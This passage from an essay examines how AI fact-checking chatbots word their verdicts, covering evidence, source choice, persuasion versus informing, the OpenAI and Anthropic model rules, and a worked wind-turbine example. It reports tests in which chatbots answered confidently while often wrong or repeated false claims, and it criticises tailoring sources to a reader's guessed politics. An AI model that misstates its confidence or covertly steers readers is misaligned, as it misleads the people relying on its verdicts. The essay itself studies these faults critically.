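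Everyone in the experiment could read the evidence, so the results don't show how much it helped. Jain and colleagues compared people with and without evidence, and found that quoted evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that improved overall accuracy. Warren and colleagues report that participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. The correlation was weak (−0.29), but it suggests that evidence may help persuade the readers least likely to accept a verdict alone.

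Evidence can mislead too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess how reliable a document was, and some took the mere presence of statistics as a sign of quality. A checker that fills its answer with figures may seem more credible than the figures justify.

### Explaining the process

A reader who suspects a checker of bias may want to know how it works before looking at its evidence. Wang and Ophir (2026, *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*) showed 526 people a political influencer's attack on a news outlet, followed by a fact-check. Participants who identified with the influencer's politics judged the post, the outlet and the checker differently from those who didn't. Explaining how the fact-checking worked narrowed the partisan gap in how credible people found the checker. The fact-check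 was no more effective when attributed to AI than when attributed to a person, even among people who strongly believed machines are objective.

This is one of the few results in which a change of wording reduced a partisan difference. It fits Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which people judge an authority partly by whether it seems neutral. But the difference was in the checker's credibility, and people can find a checker credible without changing their view of the claim. The difference can also shrink because supporters lose trust while sceptics' trust stays the same, which leaves the checker no more credible to either group.

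Explaining the process is harder for a chatbot, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. A developer can avoid this by having the software report what it has recorded, such as the searches it ran, the pages it opened and the standard it applies before calling a claim false. A link for reporting mistakes would give readers some of the voice that Tyler describes, if somebody reads the reports.

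### Choosing sources

If few people click on a link, it persuades mostly through the name of the source. A survey that Reeves describes in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) found that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands cited. It would therefore be tempting to have a chatbot cite Fox News to conservatives and The Guardian to liberals.

*Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 682 Americans read a false political story that favoured either their own side or the other side. They then saw an AI verdict that cited a source from their own side, a source from the other side or a third party. Citing a source from the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side, but it did not help in every case. For example, it helped when a conservative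 read that a conservative outlet had rejected a story that flattered conservatives.

This fits both the Bayesian model of trust and the example of the Republican senator who rejected the death panel rumour, since a source is most convincing when it goes against its own side.

A checker can therefore choose a source to suit the claim without knowing anything about the reader. If a false story flatters conservatives, the verdict can cite a conservative outlet that rejected it, and every reader can see the same citation. Zhu and colleagues' result supports this for readers on the side the story favours. Readers on the other side need less persuading. The outlet must have reported the matter accurately, and sometimes no outlet on the favoured side has reported it at all.

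### Informing and persuading

Whether a wording works depends on its purpose. Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Five rules for evidence communication* that people who communicate evidence should aim to inform, not persuade. They also recommend balance without false balance, disclosing uncertainty, stating how good the evidence is, and warning people about misinformation in advance.

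The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What we don't understand about trust* (2013) that more trust is a poor goal, because trusting someone untrustworthy does harm. People should trust those who deserve it, so an institution should try to be trustworthy and give others the means to check whether it is.

If developers judge a checker by how many minds it changes, they give it an incentive to exaggerate when the evidence is thin, and they don't penalise it for persuading people of a mistake. Persuasion can save lives when a false rumour is keeping people from a vaccine, and a checker that only sets out the evidence may then look negligent. Costello and colleagues' chatbot did a lot of good under instructions to persuade, but its facts were almost all accurate.

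Informing readers instead of trying to persuade them may do less harm than the objection assumes. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits. People who began with negative or neutral views found the balanced messages more trustworthy, and they are the readers it is most important to reach with a contested verdict.

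The worked example about trust shows why admitting an awkward fact can help. The listener was 80% sure of a claim and thought the checker as likely to be biased as reliable. Hearing "false" lowered the listener's confidence in the claim to 70% and trust in the checker from 50% to 21%. Suppose a reliable checker concedes some point to the other side in half of its "false" verdicts, while a biased checker does so in only a tenth. Hearing "false" with a concession should then lower the listener's confidence in the claim from 80% to 52% and raise trust in the checker from 50% to 57%.

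The concession is evidence only because a biased checker would seldom make it. If developers train every chatbot to open with "you raise a fair point", readers will learn nothing from the phrase and their belief should go back to 70%. A specific concession that weakens the checker's own case is harder to produce automatically.

### When fitting becomes manipulation

Good explanations take the reader into account. Few people object if a chatbot uses simpler words for a child or gives an American the temperature in Fahrenheit. A chatbot that guesses a reader's politics and adjusts its sources and tone to match is harder to defend, even if everything it says is true.

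Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to act, treats an attempt to influence someone as suspect if the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or if the person would be upset to find out. By this test, a model can clearly cite Fox News because the outlet rejected a story its own audience would like, but probably not because the person's posts suggest they are a Republican.

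It also helps to ask whether the technique would work equally well for a wrong verdict, as flattery or echoing the reader's anger would. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI's tests for political bias check whether a model amplifies a user's emotional language, covers an issue one-sidedly, or expresses personal opinions. Plain, neutral wording doesn't guarantee accuracy either, but raters on X seem to like it, and it suits readers on both sides of a public thread.

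Trying to please everyone can lead to false balance. If 18 of 20 sound studies find no effect and two find an effect, an answer with a paragraph for each side makes the evidence look evenly split. Putting the numbers in the first sentence solves most of this problem. AI debate deliberately gives both sides equal time, which protects a judge when the AI might be wrong. But the judge reads the whole exchange, while someone reading a verdict may see only two opposing paragraphs.

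The right balance depends on the kind of dispute. When people's values differ, a chatbot should describe the main positions in terms their supporters would recognise. When experts disagree, it should weight each camp by its evidence. When the public disagrees but experts don't, it can acknowledge that many people believe the claim and explain why it seems plausible, but the verdict should be as firm as the evidence. Repeating that a claim is "controversial" tells readers about opinion without answering their question.

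### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers publish rules on some of these questions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revised spec is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of the other values bear directly on verdicts: honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

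Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but not to treat its own prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The passage concerns requests such as sending an angry email. Applied to fact-checking, it would mean that a chatbot should present the evidence plainly and let readers make up their own minds.

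Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more specific about controversy. In one announcement, OpenAI asked models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. Under that version, refusing to discuss a topic or using selective emphasis could itself amount to an agenda, according to McKay in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

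Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people across political divides. It calls for balanced information on contested questions and neutral terms instead of loaded ones, and discourages Claude from volunteering opinions on divisive issues. This reticence mainly applies when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will dislike it.

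The constitution separates disputes much as the immigration examples do, while the parts of OpenAI's Spec described here put more weight on the user's own reasoning. The two approaches would lead to similar answers on most claims. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference in style, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Under either approach, the hardest judgment is still whether the evidence on a particular claim is clear enough to state a verdict plainly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases, which contested verdicts often are.

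The choice of rules also raises the question of who is entitled to make them. OpenAI shows some awareness of this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users, because training them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good would be hard to reconcile with people's autonomy. That limits OpenAI's influence over values, but someone at the company still decides what counts as objective.

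Publishing rules for an AI model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and GPT-4.1 scored 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including one against political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. The scores don't show which model behaves better, because the companies' rules differ. Both companies have since replaced these models and revised their rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

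### How confident chatbots sound

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test whether chatbots' wording matches what they know. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff spent ten weeks asking leading models the same questions every day. There were 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers on five criteria:

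- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty and citing good sources
- timeliness
- consistency between days and between ways of asking
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring faults were more mundane, such as presenting old figures as current or describing a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. One model abandoned a coherent answer.

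Adding a phrase such as "as of March, in England" would have fixed many of these faults. It specifies exactly when and where the verdict applies, and doesn't weaken it as "probably" would. The daily questions suggest another remedy. If a chatbot's answer changes from Sunday to Monday while the facts stay the same, the developer has good evidence that the chatbot's confident tone is unjustified on both days, and can make it hedge on similar questions.

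Full Fact wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and 22 questions are too few to support conclusions about chatbots in general. Other tests had similar results, though. BMJ (2026) reports a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions. Half of the responses were problematic, but the chatbots consistently answered confidently, with few caveats, and declined to answer only twice. In August 2026 Full Fact found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after its journalists had published corrections. If a chatbot sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, readers can't tell from its tone which answers to check.

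### One verdict, written twice

One of the eight claims in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without generating as much energy as went into building it. The claim came from an online meme that misrepresented a longer quotation. According to the evidence the AI used, the original passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Studies don't show that producing turbines takes more energy than the turbines generate over their working lives.

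A chatbot could answer a person who asks about the meme like this:

> False (31% certain). This debunked myth is popular with people who oppose clean energy. Experts agree that wind power is good for the planet, and every credible source confirms it.

The verdict is defensible, but the text around it is bad. Few readers would understand the certainty score. The second sentence attacks the reader's motives, and the third changes the subject from energy to whether wind power is good, which is partly a question of values. A sceptic learns only what a biased checker would also have said.

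A better answer would be:

> This meme is misleading. Within three years, a wind turbine on a good site can generate as much energy as it took to build. The meme is right that a turbine on a very poor site might never do so, but the passage it comes from made both points, and the meme leaves out the first. The passage and a study of turbines' lifetime energy are linked below. This verdict covers only energy, and doesn't settle whether turbines are worth their cost or belong in a particular landscape.

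Calling the claim "misleading" rather than "false" is a choice. Because of the word "could", the meme's sentence is literally true of a badly placed turbine, but most readers will take it as a claim about turbines in general, which is false. If a checker wrote "false", people could reply that the sentence is accurate, and the argument would then be about the checker instead of turbines.

The experiments support some of the other choices better than others, and none of them tested the whole answer.

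| Choice in the better answer | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Puts the main evidence in the answer, with links as a supplement | Evidence: few people click on links, and Warren and colleagues' participants relied most on evidence they could open beside the verdict |
| Gives a figure for the payback time and not a vague phrase | Some evidence, from experiments on official statistics |
| Cites the passage that the meme itself used | Inference from Zhu and colleagues' result about sources that readers on one side accept |
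| Concedes the case of the poor site | Theory, with some support from experiments on balanced messages |
| Uses neutral wording and leaves out motives | Some evidence, from ratings of notes on X, and judgment |
| Omits the certainty score | Judgment: an uncalibrated score would sway readers without informing them |
| Says "misleading" and not "false" | Judgment about what readers will take the meme to mean |
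| Separates energy from cost and landscape | Judgment about where a checker's competence ends |
| Gives every reader the same answer | Judgment about manipulation |
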